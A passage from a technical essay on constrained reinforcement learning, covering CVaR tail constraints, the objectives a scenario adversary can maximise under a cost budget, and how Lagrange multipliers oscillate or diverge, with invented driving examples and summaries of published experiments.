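The main practical objection to CVaR is that it leaves most of the data unused. Estimating it over the worst 2% of outcomes uses only two episodes from a batch of 100. Chow and colleagues used 500,000 simulated trajectories for a small problem in which a buyer decides when to accept a fluctuating price. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) raises the same objection to methods that estimate the gradient of CVaR directly, and computes CVaR from a distributional critic instead.

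This objection is weaker when CVaR is only the constraint. In Chow and colleagues' update, every episode still contributes to the main objective, so the policy keeps learning how to make progress from uneventful driving. But it learns about safety from very few of the episodes in each update.

One remedy is to choose the scenarios. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) pairs a policy with a sampler that searches for riskier conditions, such as harder roads, and also trains the policy on a share of the episodes larger than $\alpha$. Only the sampler has access to the conditions, and the designers need some control over the simulator.

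A sampler like this is a scenario adversary. It supplies more tail scenarios, but it can also change which scenarios count as the tail. Suppose it makes the hazardous classes ten times as common, and the designers set $\alpha$ to 2%. Without reweighting, the worst 2% of training scenarios would correspond to roughly the worst 0.2% of the deployment mix. The balanced policy's score over scenarios would rise from 0.145 to 0.55, and 0.50 of that would come from collisions that no policy can avoid. The weights $p(x)/q(x)$ from the reweighted budget correct this if the algorithm uses them both to locate the tail and to average over it.

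Koprulu, Simão and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-aware Curriculum Generation for Heavy-tailed Task Distributions*, address task distributions in which many kinds of situation are individually rare but together make up a substantial share. Their method, RACGEN, runs two curricula at once. The primary curriculum aims for a high average return over the target tasks, while the auxiliary one identifies rare and risky tasks that have come up in the primary curriculum and samples them more often. RACGEN achieved significantly higher returns than earlier curricula in both frequent and rare tasks. This suggests that practice on rare cases need not make a policy worse at common ones, but the result concerns return rather than safety cost, and it doesn't show how a multiplier would respond to the extra risky tasks.

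### Results with a budget of 25

Some evidence suggests that tail constraints improve safety. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023) notes that two earlier CVaR methods, one of them Yang and colleagues', produced fewer constraint violations than methods that constrain the average. Tetteh and Fleming's measurements from October 2026 are more detailed and less favourable to tail constraints.

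They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes and averaged the costs of the ten costliest, which estimates CVaR at $\alpha=10\%$. They called a policy tail-safe if this average was within the budget of 25. In their first comparison, none of the standard algorithms produced a tail-safe policy on the three navigation tasks. The worst tenth of episodes averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Even *Constrained Policy Optimization*, which met the budget on average across all episodes, had an estimated CVaR of 139.

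They then tried stricter constraints on one of these tasks. Some methods switched to avoiding hazards when a critic predicted trouble, and some gave the policy its remaining budget as an input. Others adjusted the multiplier according to the tail of the cost distribution or used a quantile critic. As the penalty on cost increased, the return fell towards zero, but the policies were still unsafe, with a cost above about 130 in the worst tenth of outcomes.

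Tetteh and Fleming also tested OQ-SAC, a method adapted from a 2025 algorithm called ORAC. It penalises the upper quarter of the predicted cost distribution and explores optimistically, trying actions that might combine high reward with low cost. The table compares it with SAC-Lagrangian on seven of their eight tasks. The first three penalise a simulated robot for moving too fast, and the other four require navigation among dense hazards. Almost all runs used a million steps of interaction, but OQ-SAC used half a million on HalfCheetah.

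| Task | Return, SAC-Lagrangian | Mean cost | Worst 10% | Return, OQ-SAC | Mean cost | Worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,255 | 308 | 597 | 2,868 | 0 | 0 |
| Ant | 2,909 | 2.9 | 6.1 | 2,656 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Walker2d | 1,273 | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1,617 | 2.4 | 10.7 |
| PointGoal2 | −0.2 | 55 | 475 | 4.6 | 58 | 358 |
| PointButton1 | −2.6 | 45 | 245 | 1.2 | 99 | 397 |
| CarButton1 | −0.3 | 49 | 331 | −0.7 | 88 | 468 |
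| PointPush1 | 0.0 | 8 | 76 | −0.1 | 20 | 204 |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every training run on three of the four speed tasks, which include a hopping robot not shown in the table, and in four of five runs on the other task, Walker2d. On HalfCheetah, it removed the severe tail seen with SAC-Lagrangian and had about 12% less return, though SAC-Lagrangian's return varied enormously between runs. On Ant, SAC-Lagrangian was already tail-safe, and OQ-SAC's return was about 9% lower, a difference within the variation between its three runs.

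OQ-SAC's safe tails are probably not due to its CVaR penalty. When Tetteh and Fleming penalized the predicted mean cost instead on HalfCheetah and the hopper, every run was still tail-safe. In single-run comparisons, ordinary Lagrangian methods with a stricter budget on the average cost also produced safe tails. The researchers also fixed OQ-SAC's multiplier by hand for each task, so the budget of 25 never enters its updates. The experiment shows that these tails can be controlled, but it doesn't test a multiplier that enforces a CVaR limit.

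No method was tail-safe on the navigation tasks, and OQ-SAC had a worse tail than SAC-Lagrangian on three of the four. A tail-safe policy must keep at least 90% of its episodes within budget, because if more than 10% exceed it, all of the worst tenth do. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that control of the tail depends on how often a policy can produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. All of OQ-SAC's HalfCheetah episodes were both, compared with only 7% on PointButton1.

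The number of hazards also seems to matter. On another navigation task, with a single training run per setting, the cost in OQ-SAC's worst tenth of outcomes was 41 with one hazard, 82 with four and 177 with eight, while its return stayed near 27. With sixteen hazards, that cost rose to 397 and the return fell to 6.8. The worst tenth was unsafe even with one hazard, and the result with two hazards did not fit the trend.

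These figures are computed over episodes, but each navigation episode has a new layout and the tested policies are deterministic. Most of the variation therefore probably comes from the layouts, so the two versions of CVaR would be similar here. They could differ widely in traffic, where other drivers are unpredictable.

### Who sets the share and the limit

A designer who uses a CVaR constraint must choose both $\alpha$ and a limit. Tetteh and Fleming apply the same budget to the tail as to the average, which is much stricter. In the driving example, keeping the limit at 0.01 would rule out all three policies for any $\alpha$ below about 15%.

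The designers could instead keep the budget on the average and add a looser limit of 0.15 on the worst 2% of scenarios. The balanced policy passes with 0.145. If the limit applied to the worst 1% instead, the balanced policy would fail with 0.19 and the timid policy would pass with 0.118. Switching to the timid policy would reduce reward on the deployment mix by 38%. If the designers care only about average cost, all of this loss is over-conservatism, since the balanced policy already meets that budget. If they have a separate reason to limit the tail, such as a legal duty or a harm that grows faster than the recorded cost, the loss results from meeting a second requirement.

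The policy in *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* takes $\alpha$ as an input, so the user can adjust its caution after training. Designers still have to choose a setting, but they can first see how much each one reduces reward.

### A tail of an uncertain mix

Calculating CVaR requires the deployment mix $p$ to determine which outcomes belong to the worst share, and the outcomes that affect it most are the ones whose frequency is hardest to measure. If unavoidable collisions occur in 0.2% of episodes instead of 0.1%, the balanced policy's average cost rises from 0.0049 to 0.0059, still well within the budget. Its score over the worst 2% of scenarios rises from 0.145 to 0.19, which exceeds a limit of 0.15 even though the policy drives the same way. An error in the frequency of a rare class has up to $1/\alpha$ times as much effect on the tail as on the average.

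Reading CVaR as a worst case over mixes answers part of this. A policy that meets a limit at $\alpha=2\%$ meets it on average even if every hazard is 50 times as common as the designers believed, so a single constraint covers a wide range of errors. It doesn't cover dangers the estimate leaves out, such as the ice missing from dry-weather recordings, because their estimated probability is zero and stays zero when multiplied by 50.

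## What the adversary should maximise when the policy has a cost budget

For a policy with a single score, a hard scenario is one where the score is low. A policy with a cost budget is scored on both reward and cost, and it can do well on one and badly on the other. A car stuck behind a broken-down lorry earns no reward but hits nothing, while a car that speeds through a junction may earn full reward and still risk a crash. Every view on which scenarios to train on needs some definition of "hard", so this is the first point on which they differ.

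Five definitions are natural. As before, $V_r^\pi(x)$ and $V_c^\pi(x)$ are the policy's expected reward and cost in scenario $x$, and $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier.

| Objective | Score that the adversary maximises |
|---|---|
| Lowest reward | $-V_r^\pi(x)$ |
| Highest cost | $V_c^\pi(x)$ |
| Lowest Lagrangian value | $\lambda V_c^\pi(x) - V_r^\pi(x)$ |
| Avoidable cost | $V_c^\pi(x) - \min_{\pi'} V_c^{\pi'}(x)$ |
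| Lagrangian regret | $\max_{\pi'}\big[V_r^{\pi'}(x)-\lambda V_c^{\pi'}(x)\big] - \big[V_r^\pi(x)-\lambda V_c^\pi(x)\big]$ |

The full Lagrangian also contains the term $\lambda d$, which doesn't affect the choice because it is the same for every policy and scenario.

The five objectives fall into two families, Lagrangian value and Lagrangian regret. The Lagrangian value, which the adversary minimises, depends only on reward when $\lambda=0$ and almost only on cost when $\lambda$ is very large. When $\lambda=0$, Lagrangian regret equals the reward regret that PAIRED estimates. As $\lambda$ grows, Lagrangian regret divided by $\lambda$ approaches avoidable cost. A designer therefore has to choose whether to subtract the best achievable score and how much weight to give cost.

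### Why reward alone or cost alone is not enough

Bossens (2023) gives the clearest treatment of that weight in *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. The paper starts from the robust constrained policy gradient (RCPG), an algorithm by Russel, Benosman and Van Baar. RCPG trains a policy with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ while an adversary picks the worst transition probabilities within a fixed distance of an estimated model. The policy tries to maximise reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, but the adversary either minimises future reward or maximises future cost, never both.

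An invented example shows what such an adversary misses. Suppose a car's next move can lead to one of three situations.

| Next situation | Future reward | Future cost | Lagrangian value at $\lambda=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck in a traffic jam | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Moving fast beside a lorry that may merge | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Stopped behind a breakdown with fast traffic approaching | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

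An adversary that minimises reward chooses the jam, and one that maximises cost chooses the lorry. Neither chooses the breakdown, even though it gives the lowest value of the Lagrangian, which the policy is maximising, for any $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 7. The jam gives the lowest value when $\lambda$ is below 0.5, and the lorry does when it is above 7.

Bossens's first change to RCPG is small. If $\hat V$ and $\hat C$ are the estimated future reward and cost of each possible next state, the adversary solves

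$$\min_P\; P^{\mathsf T}\big(\hat V-\lambda \hat C\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|P-\hat P_{s,a}\|_1\le\alpha(s,a),$$

where $\hat P_{s,a}$ is the estimated distribution over next states. The $L_1$ distance adds up the absolute changes in probability. The limit $\alpha(s,a)$ shrinks with the square root of the number of times the data contain that state and action, so the adversary has the most freedom where the data are thinnest.

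Bossens also objects to solving this problem exactly at every update. The exact solution moves probability towards whichever state currently looks worst, for all states and actions at once. One bad estimate can therefore change the dynamics everywhere, and the policy faces the hardest dynamics before it has learned anything.

### The adversarial version

Adversarial RCPG replaces the exact solver with a second network that outputs a distribution over next states. Training works as follows.

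1. The adversary starts as a copy of the estimated model.
2. The policy acts, and the adversary draws each next state.
3. The policy takes a gradient step that raises reward minus $\lambda$ times cost.
4. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises if the episode's cost exceeded the budget and falls otherwise.
5. The adversary takes a gradient step that lowers the sum of the same Lagrangian value and a penalty for straying too far from the estimated model. A second multiplier sets the weight of that penalty.

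Bossens computes the penalty's gradient on randomly drawn states and actions. If the algorithm measured the adversary's distance from the model only in states that the adversary visits, the adversary could steer episodes towards states where that distance is small and exceed the limit elsewhere.

A policy can meet its budget against a Lagrangian adversary without meeting the robust constraint, which applies to the costliest candidate model. This is because the multiplier responds to cost under the adversary's current dynamics, which may not be the costliest ones. In the three situations, suppose the budget is 0.25 and $\lambda$ starts at 2. The adversary picks the breakdown, where the cost of 0.2 is within budget, so $\lambda$ falls. Once $\lambda$ is below 0.5, the adversary switches to the jam, where the cost is zero. The policy never trains on the lorry, where its cost of 0.3 exceeds the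 budget. If $\lambda$ had started at 8, the adversary would have picked the lorry at once and $\lambda$ would have risen.

### What the 2023 experiments found

Bossens trained each algorithm 20 times for 5,000 episodes and then tested the policies on altered dynamics. One task was to manage a shop's inventory under a purchasing limit. The others were to reach a goal in a 5-by-5 grid with costly cells on the way. Tests 1A and 2A varied how often a move succeeds, 1B shifted the outcome of randomly selected moves, and 2B made half of all moves fail in the worst direction. The score is the total reward minus 500 times any excess over the budget.

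| Test | No adversary | Reward, exact solver | Cost, exact solver | Lagrangian, exact solver | Lagrangian, learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | −3,977 | −3,843 | −7,812 | 32 | −3,059 |
| Grid 1A | −134 | −4,826 | −200 | −191 | −77 |
| Grid 1B | −124 | −4,751 | −735 | −274 | −72 |
| Grid 2A | −259 | −276 | −31 | −317 | −48 |
| Grid 2B | −1,682 | −1,825 | −1,259 | −1,451 | −1,437 |

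The learned adversary beat training without an adversary in all five tests and always ranked first or second. The reward adversary did worse than no adversary in all four grid tests. These results give fair support to Bossens's argument against having the adversary target reward alone.

The evidence against aiming at cost is mixed. The cost adversary did best in both tests of the second grid, where Bossens says that avoiding cost was harder than finding the goal. In test 1A it scored −200 in every run. A policy would get that score by staying in the grid for all 200 steps, losing one point per step, and never exceeding the budget. Bossens confirms that RCPG's policies failed to find the goal there. So the cost adversary produced extremely over-conservative policies, which were safe but didn't do the task.

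The choice of objective explains only part of the learned adversary's success. Among the three exact-solver versions, which differ only in objective, maximising the Lagrangian worked best in three tests and maximising cost worked best in two. In both tests of the first grid, the exact Lagrangian version did worse than training without an adversary, while the learned version did better than training without one. Gradual training must account for much of that difference. Bossens didn't gradually train an adversary on cost alone, so the results don't show whether it would have matched the Lagrangian one.

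Some of the error margins are also large, as in the learned adversary's inventory score of −3,059 ± 1,342. With a penalty weight of 500, the score is itself a Lagrangian with a very high multiplier, so it favours caution. A designer who cares about average reward among policies within budget might rank the algorithms differently.

### The 2025 successor

*Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens and Nitanda, 2025) keeps the single adversary that optimises the Lagrangian, but changes how the policy and adversary learn. Each update includes a penalty for moving far from the previous iterate, and the adversary can change the dynamics only within fixed bounds. The paper also tests an augmented multiplier, which adds the current constraint violation to $\lambda$ so that the constraint penalty responds sooner.

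The adversary's target depends on the multiplier, so it changes sharply when a constraint starts or stops binding. Late in training, the policy takes only small steps and may be unable to respond. Their practical algorithm therefore lets the policy take large steps again whenever the adversary makes a big move.

In one experiment, a cart balances a pole while keeping its average speed low, and the policy is tested under 11 levels of distortion in the dynamics. After 200,000 training steps with the ordinary multiplier, adding the adversary lowered the average return by about 7%, from 42.5 to 39.5. The average score after penalties for excess cost hardly changed (36.1 without the adversary and 37.3 with it), but the score in the worst test condition rose from −17.8 to 12.3. One would hope for this trade-off from robust training, since the policy gives up some reward but is much better protected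 in the worst case.

The opposite happened on an inventory task. After 400,000 steps, the ordinary multiplier gave an average penalised score of −838 without an adversary and −932 with one, and the adversary also worsened the score in the worst test condition. With the augmented multiplier, the adversarial version also reached −838. Robust training therefore did not improve the final score, though the augmented version reached it within 16,000 steps, much sooner than the others. No algorithm met the inventory constraint, so all these scores come from policies that exceeded their budget.

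### Separate worst cases

If reward and cost each have their own worst case, as in Mankowitz and colleagues' method, cost is always evaluated under the dynamics that raise it most, but the usual proof for Lagrangian methods no longer applies. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* goes further by constructing a problem whose penalised and constrained versions have different optimal values.

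The problem has two states. In $s_0$ the policy earns reward, and in $s_1$ it collects a second quantity that must reach a threshold $\rho$. One action keeps it in $s_0$, and the other moves it to $s_1$ with a probability that nature may set anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. A probability of 0.75 is worst for the reward and 0.25 is worst for the constraint, so no single environment is worst for both. The paper reports a gap of 21/22 at $\rho=1$ with a discount factor of 0.5, but that threshold is infeasible, because by the paper's own formula no policy can guarantee more than 2/9. At a feasible threshold of 0.1, the formulas give an optimal value of 1.727 for the constrained problem and 1.755 for the penalised one. This gap of about 0.027 is close to the largest these parameters allow.

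Gradient methods may do worse than this gap suggests. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two candidate environments in which the policy gets stuck. Changing its action would improve the objective in one environment but worsen the constraint in the other, so the two gradients cancel even though a much better policy exists. An erratum withdraws the guarantee for the paper's proposed remedy and reports that finding a near-optimal policy is NP-hard even for rectangular uncertainty sets. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) notes that fixing $\lambda$ isn't enough, because standard robust dynamic programming still fails on the sum of two different worst cases.

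A single adversary acting on the Lagrangian avoids summing separate worst cases for reward and cost, because both are evaluated in the same environment. This does not by itself guarantee a zero duality gap. Bossens and Nitanda assume that for every candidate model some policy stays strictly within the limits, and they infer a zero gap from this. The inference is standard for one fixed model, but the results for separate worst cases are a reason to want a proof when an adversary can change the model.

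The *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization* algorithm drops the multiplier. If the policy exceeds its cost limit in the environment where its cost is highest, the next update aims only to reduce cost. Otherwise the update aims to improve worst-case reward, and the algorithm saves the best feasible policy so far. The adversary's target therefore depends on whether the policy is currently within budget. The paper's corrected guarantee leaves an error proportional to the size of the uncertainty set, so it is most informative when that set is small.

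### The three driving policies under each objective

Unlike the objectives of all these adversaries, avoidable cost and Lagrangian regret compare the policy with what is achievable. The three invented driving policies illustrate the difference. In an unavoidable collision, every policy has a reward of 0 and a cost of 1, so its Lagrangian value is $-\lambda$. The other values are as follows.

| Policy | Routine, $\lambda=1$ | Cut-in, $\lambda=1$ | Routine, $\lambda=10$ | Cut-in, $\lambda=10$ |
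|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 0.998 | 0.00 | 0.98 | −4.50 |
| Balanced | 0.968 | 0.70 | 0.95 | −0.20 |
| Timid | 0.599 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.35 |

For example, the balanced policy's value in cut-ins is 0.80 − 1 × 0.10 = 0.70 at $\lambda=1$, and 0.80 − 10 × 0.10 = −0.20 at $\lambda=10$. Its regret is the highest value in the column minus its own, which is 0 at $\lambda=1$ and 0.35 − (−0.20) = 0.55 at $\lambda=10$.

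The next table gives the highest score each adversary can reach against each policy. Training then selects the policy for which that score is lowest.

| Adversary maximises | Assertive | Balanced | Timid | Selected | Selected without unavoidable collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minus reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | none | balanced |
| Cost | 1 | 1 | 1 | none | timid |
| Minus Lagrangian value, $\lambda=1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | none | balanced |
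| Minus Lagrangian value, $\lambda=10$ | 10 | 10 | 10 | none | timid |
| Avoidable cost | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0 | timid | timid |
| Lagrangian regret, $\lambda=1$ | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.399 | balanced | balanced |
| Lagrangian regret, $\lambda=10$ | 4.85 | 0.55 | 0.39 | timid | timid |

As before, the cost maximiser always picks the unavoidable collision, where all three policies do equally badly. Subtracting the lowest achievable cost fixes this without labelled scenarios. In cut-ins the lowest cost is 0.02, so the balanced policy's avoidable cost is 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08. In unavoidable collisions its avoidable cost is 1 − 1 = 0.

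ScenePilot (Ruan et al.) uses a feasibility test for a similar purpose, but the test only classifies scenes as survivable or not, while avoidable cost is a matter of degree. If the best driver would crash in 60% of episodes and the current policy crashes in 70%, the avoidable cost is only 0.10.

But avoidable cost still selects the timid policy, because its benchmark doesn't account for reward. A fourth car that stayed parked would earn no reward and have no collisions in routine traffic or cut-ins. Its avoidable cost would be lower than the timid policy's, so this measure would select it instead. Lagrangian regret at $\lambda=1$ rejects the parked car because it gives up 0.998 in routine driving.

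### The switch near λ = 8

Which policy minimises the largest Lagrangian regret depends on two numbers. The timid policy's regret is largest in routine driving, where the assertive policy is best:

$$(1.00-0.002\lambda)-(0.60-0.001\lambda)=0.40-0.001\lambda .$$

Once $\lambda$ is above 3.5, the balanced policy's regret is largest in cut-ins, where the timid policy is best:

$$(0.55-0.02\lambda)-(0.80-0.10\lambda)=0.08\lambda-0.25 .$$

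Setting these equal gives $0.081\lambda=0.65$, so $\lambda\approx8.02$. Below that value the balanced policy has the smaller maximum regret, and above it the timid policy does. If training may mix policies at random, the change is gradual. The timid policy enters the mixture at $\lambda=3.5$ and makes up about half of it by $\lambda=8$.

On the deployment mix, by contrast, the balanced policy beats the assertive one once the multiplier exceeds about 3.1, and beats the timid one until the multiplier reaches about 147. A multiplier of 20 would therefore do no harm in ordinary training on that mix, but with a Lagrangian-regret adversary it leads to a policy that loses more than a third of the reward.

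The adversary also affects the value of the multiplier. Suppose $\lambda$ is 5 and the policy is the balanced one. Its regret is 0.15 in cut-ins and 0.03 in routine driving, so the adversary sends cut-ins. Their average cost is 0.10, ten times the budget. A multiplier updated on these episodes will rise past 8, even though the policy's cost on the deployment mix is less than half the budget. Tuning the adversary at a fixed $\lambda$ and the multiplier's step size separately will therefore not work, because $\lambda$ affects which scenarios the adversary chooses, and the costs in those scenarios change $\lambda$.

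Designers could give the adversary a fixed weight on cost, so that its objective stays the same while the policy's multiplier changes. But the designers would need to know roughly what the final multiplier should be, and the adversary would no longer search for the scenarios that most hurt the policy's current objective.

### How each objective can be gamed

An adversary that minimises reward can block the car with a closed road or a queue that never moves. The policy then receives zero reward at zero cost and learns nothing about safety. An adversary that maximises cost can instead cause collisions that the policy could not have avoided. The Lagrangian adversary can use either loophole, depending on $\lambda$. If it can choose between a closed road and an unavoidable collision, it prefers the collision for any positive $\lambda$, because the collision gives an objective value of $-\lambda$,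 which is lower than the closed road's value of zero.

Both avoidable cost and Lagrangian regret give these scenarios a score of zero, provided the adversary knows the best achievable result. In practice it has to estimate that result, and a search for the highest score tends to find the largest estimation errors. Suppose a library contains 1,000 unavoidable collisions, and in ten of them a good driver is wrongly estimated to crash only half the time. Those ten get an avoidable cost of 0.50. The balanced policy's true avoidable cost in cut-ins is only 0.08, so the adversary would fill the training run with the ten mistakes. Errors in the other direction hide real weaknesses. If no comparison policy had learned to handle cut-ins better than the balanced policy, the balanced policy's avoidable cost there would appear to be zero.

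Lagrangian regret is also hard to measure because the best policy to compare against changes with $\lambda$. If the comparison policy was trained at $\lambda=1$ and drives like the balanced policy, then at $\lambda=10$ the balanced policy's measured regret in cut-ins is zero, although its true regret is 0.55. Storing the reward and cost of every past attempt separately would help, because the training code could then recompute the best known score for any $\lambda$. That score could still be too low if no policy has yet found the best behaviour for that $\lambda$.

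Even with a perfect estimate, the designer still has to choose $\lambda$, the weight on cost. If the candidate policies include the parked car and $\lambda$ is above about 70, the parked car has the smallest maximum Lagrangian regret, although the balanced policy would still be the best choice on the deployment mix at that multiplier.

### A comparison that would settle the choice

Bossens's three exact-solver versions come closest to a fair test of adversary objectives under a budget, but they change transition probabilities in small problems and leave out avoidable cost and regret. A better experiment would use one constrained learner, such as PPO-Lagrangian, and one space of driving scenarios that includes a known share of unavoidable collisions. Five adversaries would have the same architecture, learning rate and limits on realism, and each would maximise a different one of the five scores.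 A sixth run would have no adversary. Every run should get the same number of simulator steps, including those used to run comparison policies, because the regret and avoidable-cost adversaries need extra episodes to estimate what is achievable.

The researchers should run each adversary twice, once updating the multiplier from the cost of the adversary's own episodes and once from cost reweighted to the deployment mix. Otherwise they couldn't tell whether a poor result came from the objective or from applying the budget to the wrong mix. To separate bad objectives from bad estimates, they could keep the scenario space small enough to compute the best achievable reward and cost exactly, then compare runs that use these exact values with runs that use learned estimates.

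All the policies would then drive the same held-out scenarios, drawn from the deployment mix. The comparison would exclude policies whose average cost exceeds the budget and rank the rest by average reward. At a collision rate near 0.005, testing each policy on 100,000 episodes gives a standard error of about 0.0002, which is small enough to distinguish a policy that uses half of a 0.01 budget from one that uses all of it.

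## Whether the Lagrange multiplier settles while the scenarios keep changing

A multiplier that is updated from the cost of the adversary's episodes may never settle while the adversary keeps changing the scenarios. Convergence proofs exist for a policy with a multiplier and for a policy with an adversary, but combining all three violates assumptions behind those proofs.

### Overshoot on a fixed mix

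The basic update adds a multiple of each round's excess cost to the multiplier $\lambda$, so $\lambda$ is a running total of past violations. It rises as long as cost is above the budget $d$ and peaks just as cost gets back down to $d$. The penalty is then too strong, so cost drops well below the budget, and $\lambda$ takes time to come down.

A simple model shows the pattern. Let $e$ be the excess cost and $\lambda^*$ the multiplier at which the policy would stay exactly on budget, and suppose that $e$ falls at a rate proportional to $\lambda-\lambda^*$. Treating rounds as continuous time,

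$$\dot e=-k(\lambda-\lambda^*),\qquad \dot\lambda=\eta e,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \ddot e=-k\eta\,e .$$

This is the equation of a spring without friction, so cost oscillates around the budget forever, and $\lambda$ follows a quarter of a cycle behind. Stooke and colleagues found the same lag in the training curves of a simulated four-legged robot, and saw overshoot or oscillation on most tasks in the Safety Gym benchmark. These tasks place hazards at random in each episode, but the distribution stays the same throughout training, so the oscillation doesn't require an adversary. In real training, the curvature of the reward and cost functions adds some friction, which can make the oscillation die out.

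*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the problem to the multiplier adjusting too slowly to keep up with rapid shifts in the policy's behaviour. Speeding up the multiplier is not an obvious fix, because the standard convergence proofs require it to change more slowly than the policy.

### A mix that no policy can satisfy

Suppose an adversary settles on a training mix of half routine driving and half aggressive cut-ins, with no unavoidable collisions.

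| Policy | Reward, half-and-half | Cost, half-and-half | Reward, deployment mix | Cost, deployment mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 0.750 | 0.251 | 0.990 | 0.01246 |
| Balanced | 0.885 | 0.051 | 0.966 | 0.00486 |
| Timid | 0.575 | 0.0105 | 0.598 | 0.00236 |

All three policies exceed the budget of 0.01 on the half-and-half mix, the timid one by only 0.0005. The multiplier therefore rises after every round without limit.

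With a step size of 1 and $\lambda$ starting at zero, training first picks the balanced policy, which earns the most reward on this mix. Its excess cost of 0.041 raises $\lambda$ to about 7.7 in 187 rounds, and from then on the timid policy scores higher. On the deployment mix, $\lambda$ would hover around 3.1, where training switches between the assertive and balanced policies, because the assertive policy is over budget and the balanced one is under.

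A multiplier that settles can also lead to the wrong policy. If cut-ins make up 20% of training episodes, the timid policy meets the budget but the balanced one doesn't. The multiplier settles at about 20.6, where the two policies score equally, and training switches between them, using the timid policy in about 69% of rounds. The same happens, with different numbers, whenever cut-ins make up about 8% to 47% of episodes. Training is stable in all these cases, but the policy is more cautious than the deployment mix requires.

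### Mixes that change between rounds

Most adversaries change the scenario mix often, and with a small budget the multiplier can rise much faster than it can fall. Cost can't be negative, so $\lambda$ can fall by at most $0.01\eta$ per round, whereas a round in which every episode ends in a collision raises it by $0.99\eta$. If the adversary gives the assertive policy only cut-ins for one round, $\lambda$ rises by $0.49\eta$, which takes about 61 rounds of routine driving to undo.

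The update rule also determines what a bounded multiplier can prove. Each round changes $\lambda$ by at least $\eta(\hat J_C-d)$, so after $T$ rounds

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat J_{C,t}\;\le\; d+\frac{\lambda_T-\lambda_0}{\eta T}.$$

If $\lambda$ stays bounded, the last term shrinks to zero, and the average cost over training is within the budget. But this average covers many policies on many mixes, so the final policy may still exceed the budget on the latest mix or on the deployment mix.

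### PID control of the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues recognised the basic update as integral control, which engineers usually combine with two other terms. Their PID Lagrangian method sets

$$\lambda=\max\big(0,\;K_P\,\Delta+K_I\,I+K_D\,\partial\big),$$

where $\Delta=\hat J_C-d$ is the current excess, $I$ is the running total of past excesses (with a floor at zero), and $\partial$ is the increase in cost since the last round, or zero if cost fell. Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero gives back the basic rule.

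In the spring model, the proportional term turns the equation into $\ddot e=-kK_I\,e-kK_P\,\dot e$. The added term, $-kK_P\,\dot e$, opposes the motion, as friction does, so the swings shrink. The derivative term raises the penalty while cost is still climbing towards the limit.

In experiments with the four-legged robot at cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200, adding the proportional term damped the oscillations and kept returns high. Raising $K_I$ alone also removed the oscillations, but with $K_I$ a hundred times larger, the multiplier jumped between very low and very high values from round to round, and returns fell. A multiplier that changes fast enough to follow an adversary could easily have the same problem.

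PID control responds to a change in measured cost whatever its cause. If the adversary switches from the deployment mix to the half-and-half mix, the balanced policy's cost jumps from about 0.005 to 0.051, and the proportional and derivative terms raise the penalty at once. That would be the right response if the policy had become more dangerous, but only the mix has changed. PID control doesn't stop the divergence either, because the timid policy's excess of 0.0005 keeps adding to the integral term, which Stooke and colleagues say is necessary to remove lasting violations.

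Zhang and colleagues (2026) use active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), in which a controller estimates whatever is pushing cost off target and compensates for it. The basic and PID rules are special cases of its form, and it reduced oscillation in their simulated tasks. A change of scenarios would count as such a disturbance. The better the controller cancels it, the more closely the policy keeps to the budget on the adversary's mix of scenarios, which is the wrong mix to meet the budget on.

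Another approach gives each state its own multiplier, so that the penalty can be high when another car cuts in and low on an empty road. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* trains a neural network to output these multipliers and proves that they converge under standard assumptions. It warns that such networks worsen the oscillation, partly because they may generalise badly and over-penalise safe states near hazards. In traffic, that could mean a high penalty whenever another car drifts towards the line. The method also enforces a limit in each state instead of a budget on average cost.

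### Changing the budget during training

*Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization* (Ma, Ji and Gao, 2024) changes the cost budget during training rather than the scenarios. "Adversarial" refers to two training stages with opposite aims. The method, ACPO, starts with a budget looser than the desired one and proceeds as follows.

1. It maximises reward under the current cost budget and records the reward it reaches.
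2. It minimises cost while keeping reward at that level, and the resulting cost becomes the new budget.
3. It alternates between these stages until neither improves. If the budget has converged to the wrong value, the algorithm moves it part of the way towards the desired one. When this means tightening the budget, it also switches to the nearest policy that satisfies the new limit. Then it starts again.

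The last step works in both directions. If the policy ends up far below the desired budget, ACPO raises the budget to correct for over-conservatism. On Safety Gymnasium and four-legged walking tasks, ACPO earned more reward than the usual baselines under the same budget. It enforces the limit with a barrier function, a penalty that grows steeply near the limit, so it has no multiplier that could oscillate.

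Those tasks had no scenario adversary. On the half-and-half mix, ACPO would keep tightening towards 0.01 without reaching it, since even the timid policy has a cost of 0.0105. A fixed training budget anywhere between 0.051 and 0.251 would work much better, because the balanced policy would meet it and the assertive one would exceed it. But the right range changes whenever the adversary changes the mix, and finding it requires an estimate of each policy's cost on the deployment mix, which ACPO doesn't use.

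### What the theory of environment design proves

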